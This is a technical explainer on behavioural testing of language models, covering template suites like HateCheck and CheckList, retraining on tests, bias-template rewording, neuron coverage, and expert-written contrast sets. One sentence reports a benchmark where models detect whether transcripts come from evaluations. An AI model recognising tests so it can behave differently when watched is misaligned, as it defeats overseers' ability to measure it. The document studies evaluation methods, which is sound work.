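| With set 3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 (own) | 26.1 | 23.6 | 79.8 |
| With set 4 | 34.3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 0.0 (own) | 30.3 | 80.4 |
| With set 5 | 32.2 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 0.0 (own) | 80.1 |

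The retrained models almost stopped failing on their own sets. On the other annotators' sets, the failure rate fell in all 20 comparisons, but only from an average of 29% to 21%, and in 13 of the 20 it was still between 10% and 30%. The models had therefore learned something general about offensive language, but much less than a tester would conclude from checking the repair only with her own templates.

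After retraining, the F1 score on the ordinary test set moved by less than half a point in either direction. Bhatt and colleagues infer that this set lacked the kinds of sentence the templates cover, so it could not measure how the retraining had improved the model. But if the set resembles what users write, the failures that retraining fixed were too rare to matter much. They say that the test set resembled the training data, but that doesn't show how closely either resembled real use.

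All the templates produced offensive sentences, because the researchers wanted above all to avoid missing any. A program that flagged every text would therefore have had a failure rate of 0% on all five sets. The retrained models did not flag every text, since the share of correct alarms on the ordinary test set stayed close to 80%, but the template results alone could not have shown this.

#### How far the author matters

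Part of the spread between the sets comes from their mix of capabilities. Two annotators wrote no templates for unsafe content, for example. The number of cases per capability matters as well. Typing errors and inserted punctuation account for about 45% of the cases in set 1. Weighting each capability by its number of cases gives the original model a failure rate of about 42%, while counting all capabilities equally gives 37%. (Neither figure matches the 38.0% in the paper's summary, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

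The choice of templates within a capability made a much larger difference. These are the original model's failure rates, in percent, on two of the capabilities:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 18.7 | 0.2 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 98.5 |
| Unsafe content | 6.0 | 28.3 | none | 56.0 | none |

Bhatt and colleagues first saw the results for set 1, where violence and unsafe content had the lowest failure rates. They suggested that such content tends to contain telltale words that the model had learned. But violence had by far the highest failure rate on set 5, as did unsafe content on set 4. With either of those annotators' templates, they would have had to explain a high failure rate instead.

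The violence results also give a rough idea of r. If all the violence cases by one author count as a cluster, r is the variance of the failure rates between authors divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average:

r ≈ 0.143 / (0.343 × 0.657) ≈ 0.6

At that value, thousands of violence cases by these five authors give about as much information as eight independent ones (5 / 0.6). For insults, the original model's failure rates were between 13% and 21% on sets 2 to 5, which gives an r of about 0.01. An estimate from four or five authors is very uncertain, but the difference shows that a tester cannot assume one value of r for a whole suite.

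### Training on the tests

Developers are tempted to retrain models on a suite because this quickly lowers the failure rate. Luz de Araujo and Roth studied the side effects in two papers, first with HateCheck and then with CheckList's own suites. In the first, *Checking HateCheck* (2022), they fine-tuned BERT classifiers on part of HateCheck. In separate experiments, they held out one of its 29 tests, one of its seven target groups, or one of its 11 classes of tests, such as negation or counter-speech.

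The classifiers improved on the held-back tests and groups, but their accuracy on the held-back classes fell slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Training on one negation test helped with another, but training on the other ten classes did not help with negation.

After training on HateCheck, the classifiers scored lower on ordinary tweets. In one harmless tweet, somebody asked for a scholarship and put a space after almost every letter. The classifier gave "not hateful" a probability of 98.5% before the training and 1.4% afterwards. HateCheck includes misspelt words and spaced letters because people use them to get hate speech past filters, and all its cases of this kind are hateful. The classifier had probably learned that odd spacing means hate, a shortcut much like treating "cat" as a sign of contradiction in SNLI. This flaw does little harm if HateCheck is used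 only for testing, but it misleads a model trained on it.

In their 2023 paper, Luz de Araujo and Roth repeated the exercise with CheckList's three tasks. To prevent a model from looking good on the suite alone, they combined its average pass rate s with its score a on ordinary data in a harmonic mean:

G = 2sa / (s + a)

G is low if either the pass rate or the score on ordinary data is low. A model with a 90% pass rate and a 4% score on ordinary data gets a G of only 7.7%. The following results, in percent, are for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mix of ordinary data and suite cases.

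| Task | Before suite training | Tests seen in training | Unseen tests | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

The gains on familiar tests were about 20 points in every task. Most of that gain carried over to unseen tests for sentiment, but almost none did for reading comprehension, where the model got slightly worse on unseen classes. Training on one test can even make a model fail another in the same class. A model trained on "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and its reversal, which are duplicates, may learn that pairs of this form are always duplicates and then fail on "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?", where the reversal means something else.

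When the second stage trained only on the suite, the reading model passed nearly all the tests, but its share of exactly correct answers on ordinary questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way learned to answer with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. Constant answers like these pass invariance tests but would fail the simple questions with known answers, which the models answered almost perfectly. When the second stage mixed in ordinary data, the score on ordinary questions was still 83.4%. The models of Bhatt and colleagues probably kept their F1 scores because their training always included the original data.

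A sentiment model whose second stage of training used only before-and-after tests labelled 95% of film-review sentences negative but only 0.3% of the suite's simple test sentences, though the true share was between 43% and 48% in both sets. It had evidently learned to tell the two kinds of text apart and gave nearly every sentence of a kind the same answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for the time being.

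Current general models can often recognise a test without any such training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores do not show that the models behave differently when tested.

### Rewording bias templates

Many suites that measure social bias use only a handful of templates, so their results depend heavily on the wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias studies by hand. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". A small group of specialists voted on which new versions to keep. The researchers then tested RoBERTa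 models for four tasks on both the old and new templates.

For sentiment, they tested whether each template's sentences got significantly more positive scores when they were about men, when they were about women, or in neither case. Of the 40 reworded templates, 13 gave a different result from the original. That count somewhat overstates the instability, because a small change in the scores can push a result across the significance threshold. Nine of the 13 changed from favouring men to no significant difference, three changed from no significant difference to favouring men, and only one switched from favouring one gender to favouring the other.

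The reversals were clearer in natural language inference. The original template put a statement about an occupation in the active voice, and the model answered "neutral" 11.4 percentage points less often when the hypothesis named a woman than when it named a man. When the statement was in the passive voice, the model answered "neutral" 17.5 points more often for a woman. Averaged over the three rewordings, one of the two bias measures for this task went from −0.037 to 0.007, changing sign and shrinking by 81% in magnitude.

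The largest changes came in a task where RoBERTa fills in a missing word. The measure was the share of character traits that the model associated more strongly with male words than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

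Someone using only the first template would conclude that the model associates most traits with women, and someone using only the second would conclude the opposite. Over all four rewordings, the average share for negative traits was 55.3%, which is 162% above the original figure. Yet in each row, the shares for positive and negative traits differ by no more than five points. None of the three wordings suggests that RoBERTa strongly associates good traits with one sex and bad traits with the other, and that conclusion varies less with the wording than the shares do.

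Changing "is" to "was" alters a sentence's meaning slightly, which Seshadri and colleagues allowed, but it is hard to see why the past tense should make a trait more male. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports findings consistent with this for a wider set of models and more varied changes to the sentences. A tester can reduce the problem by using many templates and reporting how much the result varies between them. IssueBench uses thousands of templates, compared with one in the table's first row.

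### Measuring coverage inside the model

Bhatt and colleagues point out that a tester can always write more templates and has no obvious stopping point. If a round of testing finds no new faults, the model may be sound or the templates may be poor. Counting the test cases or the capabilities covered does not show which, because a large set can find fewer faults than a small one, and a template that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

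Software engineers have a partial answer in coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. A neural network runs nearly all its code on every input, so researchers count patterns of internal activity instead. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, divide the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data into sections, called bins. A test case covers a bin if it produces a value in that range, and

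coverage = bins covered by at least one case / all bins

BERT has millions of such values for a single text, and many have little to do with the task. The researchers therefore train a filter to identify the words and word pairs that matter most to the model's predictions, and count only the activity connected with those.

They used the measure to remove redundant cases from CheckList's suites, since such cases make a suite larger without adding to what a tester learns from it. Starting from 1,500 cases per test, their program discarded any case that did not add to the coverage of the cases already chosen. After "I liked the cabin crew", for example, it discarded "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" because they activated the same bins. On the sentiment suite, this removed about 63% of the cases on average.

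The paper also says that the smaller suites find faults better, with failure rates 13.8 percentage points higher for BERT and 7.3 points higher for RoBERTa. These figures come from the best of ten settings for each test. On average across the settings, BERT's failure rate rose by 1.6 points and RoBERTa's fell by 1.9, so the filter did not reliably increase the share of failing cases. Even a higher failure rate would not make the estimate more accurate, because discarding cases changes the weights s(k), and the new weights may be no closer to what users write than the old ones.

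There is no known level of coverage at which a tester can stop. On a large RoBERTa model, a set of about 1,000 difficult inference examples covered 17.5% of the bins, and adding two more sets raised this only to 18.5%. Nobody knows how many of the remaining bins ordinary text would reach, or whether the model makes mistakes there. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which the companies behind most commercial models do not provide.

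## Counterfactual examples written by experts

Sentences from templates may be unlike anything users write. Testers can avoid this problem by editing examples from an existing test set. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed that the experts who build a dataset make these edits by hand. The expert picks a test example, called the pivot, and writes one or more close variants whose correct answers usually differ from the pivot's. Together these form a contrast set. The variants keep most of the pivot's wording, including any words a model might use as a shortcut, so a model that uses the shortcut will tend to repeat its first answer when the correct answer has changed.

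### The local decision boundary

The possible inputs to a model can be pictured as points on a map, with a border between points that have different correct answers. If a dataset has gaps, a model can learn a much simpler border and still score well. Language is too varied for anyone to fill all the gaps, so Gardner and colleagues check the border only near individual test examples.

They define the local decision boundary around a pivot x as the set of all labelled points within a distance ε of it:

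B(x) = {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d is a distance function and y′ is the correct label of x′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from B(x), usually one in which y′ differs from the pivot's own label. A model f handles the set correctly only if

f(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. In the published results, each set includes the pivot, the original test example.

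The definition does not say which distance to use or how to sample. Suppose the pivot is "We ate spaghetti with forks" and d counts the words that differ. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 100,000 sentences differ from the pivot in one word. Most are nonsense, and a random sample would almost never include "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where the "with" phrase describes the spaghetti instead of the eating. An expert would think of that sentence at once. Instead of specifying a distance function and a sampling method, Gardner and colleagues let experts decide what counts as a small change and which changes are worth testing.

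A contrast set contains only a few of the possible neighbours, and adding more can only lower a model's consistency. The consistency score is therefore an upper limit on how well the model follows the true boundary around the pivots.

### How experts write the edits

The expert first lists the phenomena that the dataset should test. She then picks examples from the test set as pivots, edits each one to target a phenomenon from the list, and records that phenomenon. With this record, she can break down a model's score by phenomenon instead of guessing why the model failed. The edits should test only skills that the dataset already covers, because their purpose is to measure those skills more accurately.

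The expert writes her edits without looking at any model's answers, because keeping only the edits that BERT got wrong would make the set reflect BERT's particular weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues do allow her to try a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena to focus on. They advise against giving the work to paid online workers, who may not understand exactly what the dataset is for. They also doubt that a program could write the edits, since a program that can reliably edit an example so that its correct answer changes usually has to be able to do the task.

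Three of their ten datasets show how much the work varies.

**DROP** is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages on American football, censuses and wars, most of which are meant to require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The workers who wrote the questions left easy patterns in them. The most common answer to "How many...?" is 2, and questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage. The experts added reasoning steps to some questions and reversed the meaning of others, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest". They also changed the order of events by rearranging the passage or the question, or by swapping the dates.

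In **NLVR2**, a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The experts edited either the sentence or the photographs. If the photographs show two dogs, changing "There is at least one dog" to "There is exactly one dog" makes the sentence false. If the sentence says there are more dogs on the left than on the right, and the left photograph shows two dogs and the right shows one, replacing the right photograph with a picture of two dogs makes the sentence false.

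**English parsing** means working out which words in a sentence belong together. The experts edited prepositional phrases by keeping the preposition and changing only the noun phrase after it. For example, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the phrase described the demanding instead of the talks. They then corrected the analysis of the sentence. Few sentences in the test data allowed such an edit, and each edit took 10 to 15 minutes, compared with one to three minutes for most datasets.

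Some edits leave the answer unchanged. In one sentence from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news articles, Colonel Collins followed a normal career "once she was picked" as an astronaut. Moving the "once" clause to the front keeps the order of events, but changing "once" to "before" reverses it.

*VisualFLIP* (2026), a newer benchmark of edited images, replaces an expert's judgement of what counts as a small change with explicit instructions. A model plans the edits, and the instructions require it to list everything in the image that must stay the same and explain why no smaller change would flip the answer.

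### Results for ten datasets in 2020

Gardner and colleagues tested one model per dataset, each at or near the best of its time. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP and Quoref, which use an F1 score that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The parsing score covers only whether the model attached the targeted phrase correctly.

| Dataset | Task | Sets | Edits per set | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
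|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 479 | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 488 | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 239 | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a prepositional phrase attach to? | 150 | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 217 | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
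| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 623 | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Questions that need pronouns resolved | 415 | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 70 | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Is an answer about time plausible? | 646 | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

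Every model scored lower on the edited examples, by 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM and by up to 25.7 on DROP. Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing the rows because the models, set sizes and kinds of edit differ.

For DROP, they broke down the model's score on 100 of the edited examples by type of edit:

| Edit | Examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reverse part of the meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
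| Change the order of events | 25 | 47.3 |

The model did best on the edits that made questions longer and more complicated, which suggests that added difficulty was not its main problem. It did worst on the order of events, where the original data contained a shortcut. For questions about which of two events came first, a score of 47.3 is close to what guessing would give. The groups are small, though, so a 20-point difference between a group of 38 examples and a group of 25 could be due to chance.

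The same breakdown for MATRES is less informative. The model got 66.5% right when the expert had changed the order in which the events appeared and 60.0% when she had changed a word like "once". The gap is only about one standard error, though Gardner and colleagues read it as a difference in ability.

### People on the same examples

The scores could also have fallen because the edited examples are harder or badly written. To check this for four of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues themselves answered at least 100 original examples and one edit of each. Nobody answered examples they had written.

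| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The researchers conclude that people do about as well on both versions. This is convincing for IMDb, where people's scores barely fell. On Quoref, people's scores fell nearly half as much as the model's, so part of the model's drop may come from harder or less clear questions. They did not test people on DROP, where the model's score fell furthest and many edits deliberately added a reasoning step.

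### What consistency adds to accuracy

Consistency is lower than accuracy on the individual examples unless the model gets each set either entirely right or entirely wrong. The strict scores in VAR-MATH were lower than the loose ones for the same reason. A gap between accuracy and consistency is therefore not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

When each set has one pivot and one edit, the two accuracies a and b also limit how high or low consistency can be:

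a + b − 1 ≤ consistency ≤ the smaller of a and b

If errors on the pivots and the edits are unrelated, consistency should be about ab. The table compares ab with the published consistency, in percent.

| Dataset | Lowest possible | If errors are unrelated | Highest possible | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| UD English | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

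For IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, consistency adds little information beyond the two accuracies. Both accuracies are high, so consistency can only fall within a narrow range, and the published values are close to the product of the two accuracies.

The comparison is valid only if the first accuracy covers the same pivots. It does for parsing, because Gardner and colleagues state that 64.7% is the score on the original versions of the edited sentences. It should for IMDb, since *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes the published set as 488 original reviews and 488 edited ones. But the published consistency of 77.8% is below the lowest possible value by about one review. The figures may contain a small error, or the 93.8% may come from a slightly different set of reviews or a different training run.

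For NLVR2, the first accuracy was probably measured on the whole test set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, reports an ordinary score of about 76% for the same model on that dataset, which matches the 76.4% in the table. If the pivots were easier or harder than average, multiplying the two accuracies would give a misleading prediction.

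For BoolQ, by contrast, the published consistency of 59.0% is much higher than expected. With nearly five edits per set, unrelated errors would give about 17%. Either the model's errors were concentrated in a few sets or the sets varied greatly in size. With only 70 sets, a few large ones on difficult passages could account for most of the errors.

Consistency is most useful when a model favours one answer. Given pairs of a true and a false claim, a model that always answers "false" gets 50% of the individual claims right but none of the pairs. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) uses consistency because it found that models could reach high accuracy by doing well on the false claims while failing on the true ones.

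### The parser that rarely changed its answer

The parsing score of 17.3% is below chance. Each phrase can reasonably attach to either the verb or the noun, so choosing between them at random would get both sentences of a pair right 25% of the time.

The three published percentages are enough to reconstruct how the parser did on the 150 pairs:

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
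| Original right | 26 | 71 |
| Original wrong | 43 | 10 |

In 114 pairs (76%), the parser got exactly one of the two sentences right. If it always attached "with" to either the verb or the noun, it must have made the same choice for both sentences of each of these pairs. It apparently based that choice on the words before "with", such as "demanded talks", and mostly ignored whether "commanders" or "great urgency" came next.

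*TwinPast* (2026), a test of models that watch video, separates this kind of failure from ordinary mistakes. The two videos in each pair end with the same frames but begin differently, so the same question has a different right answer for each. *TwinPast* reports how often a model gives the two videos different answers, and how often both are right when it does. It also counts pairs in which each video gets the other's answer, because random variation would produce as many of these as correct pairs. By the same method, the parser gave different answers in at most 36 of the 150 pairs (24%). Both answers were right in 26 of those pairs and reversed in at most 10, so the parser did respond to the noun phrase occasionally.

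Ordinary test data is unlikely to reveal this. The combination "demanded talks with" is rare, so a test set will seldom contain it twice with different attachments, and a parser with a fixed preference may happen to get a single occurrence right. Attaching phrases like this is also a small part of a parser's task. Gardner and colleagues note that the same type of parser attaches 95.7% of words correctly on the Penn Treebank, the standard test for English. Experts would have to analyse many more sentences by hand before the problem showed up by chance.

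The experts chose sentences that are difficult to parse. Even before the edits, the parser got 64.7% of these attachments right, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general. The low consistency is therefore much better evidence of how the parser handles ambiguous phrases than of how it parses everyday text.

### Newer models on contrast sets

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, repeated the test on eight of the ten datasets, leaving out photographs and parsing. They prompted Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on the training data for all eight. Its consistency was well above the 2020 results on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but still low on every dataset except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, scores on the ordinary test improved without a matching rise in consistency. Having the model write out its reasoning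 first did not raise consistency on any dataset.

Gupta and colleagues compared consistency with the score on the pivots alone, which avoids the uncertainty in the 2020 table. Part of the gap still arises because consistency requires several right answers at once. The IMDb set has also become too easy to reveal much. The best of their accurate sentiment models got 95.7% of the edited reviews right, compared with 84.2% for BERT in 2020.

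Much of the later evidence comes from new datasets built on the same idea. CondaQA tests negation with questions about Wikipedia passages. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), its builders took 1,289 passages and had paid online workers edit each in three ways: paraphrasing the negation, changing which part of the sentence it applies to, and removing it. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, tested two small Llama models on CondaQA without worked examples.

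| Score | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers right | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| Right on the original and the paraphrase | 52.3 | 62.5 |
| Right on the original and the changed scope | 17.7 | 30.1 |
| Right on the original and all three edits | 2.1 | 14.8 |

If errors were unrelated and equally common on all four passages, the smaller model would get all four right about 6% of the time and the larger one about 12%. The larger model did slightly better than this, and the smaller one did worse. The smaller model also did far better on paraphrases than on changes of scope, which suggests that it often gave the same answer regardless of the passage.

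Tan and Blanco also gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on CondaQA. With negations like "unable" and "careless", the extra training raised its consistency from 12.7% to 33.4%. The larger Llama model's consistency barely changed, from 14.8% to 15.3%. Both Llama models are tiny by late-2026 standards, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems.

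*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) shows how differently a model can respond to the two kinds of edit. A research model had to work out which of two places in an artificial network could be reached from a starting point, and a program changed one of the stated connections. Late in training, the model was right on 96.8% of 345 examples after edits that preserved the answer, but on only 20.9% of the same examples after edits that changed it. Earlier in training, the figures were 79.4% and 62.6%. An invariance test alone would have shown only the improvement. The paper notes that the model could answer correctly after an answer-preserving edit by ignoring the edit, though answer-changing edits may also have been harder to generalise to.

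Mathematics provides the best evidence on stronger models. For *MATH-Perturb*, twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds edited 279 of the hardest problems from a school-competition dataset, changing as little text as possible. Each problem received a simple edit and a hard edit, the kind that rules out the original method. Both edits change the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

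| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The two highest-scoring models, both reasoning models, did almost as well when only the answer changed, so they were not simply repeating memorised answers. Their scores fell by about 15 points when the solution method had to change as well.

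In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third must both sit next to the second. The three must still be in consecutive seats, but now with the second speaker in the middle. This is true of a third of their possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the edited problem correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the 10 wrong attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original solution.

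Hard edits also make the problems more difficult, so the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors to look for the cause. They attributed 40% to memorised methods or assumptions that no longer applied. Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the models date from 2024.

Newer models can still fail on individual edits. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports results for olympiad problems that experts altered using their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions. On one problem, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20% correct after edits that kept the answer the same. On another, Qwen3.5 fell from 100% to 10% after the experts made the problem impossible to solve. These two problems illustrate large drops but do not show how often such edits make a model fail.

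## What expert-written counterfactuals miss

A model can score well on a contrast set and still have faults that no expert thought to look for. Gardner and colleagues concede this, saying they do not expect intuition, even that of experts, to reveal every gap in a dataset. They reply that no other kind of test set can prove a model sound either, and that the upper limit a contrast set puts on a model's ability is often more useful than a score on test data with the same gaps as the training data. How far the true ability lies below that limit depends largely on how varied the edits are.

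### How much two editors overlap

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two paid online workers. The workers had to reverse the review's sentiment, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. To compare the two edits of a review, the researchers marked where each worker had replaced or inserted words and computed the Jaccard similarity:

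J = positions that both changed / positions that either changed

The average overlap between two workers' edits was 25.5%, which means that if both changed the same number of positions, they had about 41% of them in common. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest, which offer more places to edit.

One person's edit is therefore a small sample of the possible edits, and the published dataset includes only one of each review's two edits, chosen at random. But edits in different places can test the same skill. The researchers found eight common patterns, such as adding sarcastic quotation marks, changing a rating from 3 stars to 8, or turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic".

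Experts may make harder edits than paid workers do. Gardner and colleagues' experts edited the same 488 test reviews as Kaushik and colleagues' paid workers, and BERT got 84.2% of the experts' versions right. Kaushik and colleagues' most comparable BERT model, which scored nearly the same on the original reviews, got 88.3% of the workers' versions right. This gap is at the edge of what chance could produce.

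### Faults peculiar to one model

Experts write their edits without looking at any model's answers, so they don't search for the particular faults of the model a company wants to use. For example, the classifier that Luz de Araujo and Roth trained on HateCheck had learned to treat spaces between letters as a sign of hate. An expert who edits tweets to change their meaning is unlikely to find this fault, because they have no reason to space out the letters of a harmless tweet.

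The pivots are not always independent of models either. DROP and Quoref used earlier models to filter out questions those models could answer. The experts therefore edited questions that were in the datasets partly because an older model had failed them.

The best argument for keeping models out of the editing is that a fair comparison needs a fixed test set that targets none of the models being compared. A team that wants to find its own model's faults can search for them separately, as long as it doesn't report the results as a typical failure rate.

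### Harder questions and doubtful labels

Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set should not introduce new challenges, but some of their own edits do. On Quoref, the experts asked for a person's nationality instead of their name, asked about the person's father, put extra sentences between a pronoun and the name it refers to, and replaced names with rarer ones. All of these can make a question harder. For ROPES, one strategy was to add reasoning steps. In one example, two people put sugar in their tea, and the edited version has them exchange the sugar first.

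Other edits leave room for doubt about the answer. In a Quoref passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must "stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who is armed. The expert changed the end to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets", which suggests that Tung-Tze is the one armed. If the edit was meant to change the answer, the original answer was Helm, but many readers would have said Tung-Tze before the edit too.

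Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on small samples from four of the datasets, so their results leave much room for such problems. The table adds an approximate 95% range for the drop in people's scores. This range assumes 100 examples of each version, the minimum they used, and treats every answer as either right or wrong.

| Dataset | People's drop | Plausible range | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
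| IMDb | 0.4 | −6 to 7 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 1.2 | −7 to 9 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 6.8 | −1 to 14 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 3.0 | −9 to 15 | 15.2 |

The model's drop is clearly larger than people's only on IMDb. On PERSPECTRUM, people's true drop could be as large as the model's, and on Quoref and ROPES it could be nearly as large. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, because people answered both versions of the same examples. Besides DROP, the check left out MC-TACO and English parsing, where models' scores also fell steeply.

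A better check is to measure people's consistency as well as their accuracy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports these human scores for CondaQA, the negation dataset with three edits per passage, alongside results for newer models.

| CondaQA score | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original passages | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
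| Right on the original and all three edits | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

People fail almost a fifth of the groups, so a tester should not expect a model to reach 100%. But both models score more than 30 points below people, and difficult or badly labelled edits cannot fully explain a gap that large. The models date from December 2024 and January 2025, so stronger models may have closed part of the gap.

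### Several changes at once

An edit that reads naturally often changes more than one thing. One of the IMDb experts turned a positive review negative with edits that included changing "the greatest film" to "the most horrendous film", "rich" to "low budgeted", and "a beautiful artistic act" to "a less than beautiful artistic act". If a model still labels the review positive, the tester can't tell which of these phrases caused the error. If the model labels it negative, it may have relied on "horrendous" alone.

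In MATRES, the dataset on the order of events, the experts recorded which features they had changed. The shares of edits that changed each feature add up to 114% because some edits changed several, such as a verb's tense and the order in which the events appear. Those edits count towards the model's score on each feature they changed, which makes the scores harder to compare.

The tester can reduce this problem by writing several edits of one original example, each with a single purpose, as CondaQA does. A model that answers correctly about the negated passage but fails when the negation is removed has probably used a shortcut. A model that fails only when the negation is present probably cannot handle it.

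Even a clean edit is limited evidence of cause. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' decisions, distinguishes a minimal edit from the text that would have existed if one fact had been different. For example, a job application from someone with ten more years of experience would differ in much more than that number. *LIBERTy* uses texts from a known causal process, in which changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it. Explanations based on language models' minimal edits do well when compared with human edits, which are also minimal, but poorly when compared with these texts.

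### Dependence on a dataset and its builders

Experts need an existing test set to edit, and each contrast set covers only the area around one example from that test set. If a dataset contains film reviews but no customer complaints, small edits to the reviews are unlikely to produce any complaints. Sometimes, as with English parsing, experts can use only a few of the examples.

The expert also has to know what the dataset is meant to test. Gardner and colleagues think this is a modest requirement, because a dataset's builders should already have thought about it. But they acknowledge that BoolQ has no clear list of phenomena it is meant to test, since its questions come from ordinary Google searches.

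Other researchers may struggle to use what the experts knew about their edits. The published DROP contrast set does not label the edits by type, and its creators told Gill and colleagues that they had kept their instructions loose because they were writing the edits themselves. A member of Gill's team tried to identify the types by hand but could not reliably pick out the edits that reversed a question's meaning, and found only about 20 that changed the order of events in a passage.

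### Training on human edits

Researchers have also used human edits as training data, which gives indirect evidence of how varied the edits are. Counterfactually augmented data pairs original examples with edited versions that have different labels. If the edits cover most of what determines the right answer, training on them should help a model handle unfamiliar text.

It did for sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on either 3,400 original film reviews or 1,700 originals and their edited versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

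| Training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Tweets | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| Originals and edits | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Simpler models showed one reason for the gain. Trained only on the originals, they treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. The workers had left such words in place when they reversed the sentiment, so in the combined data the words appeared about equally often with both labels.

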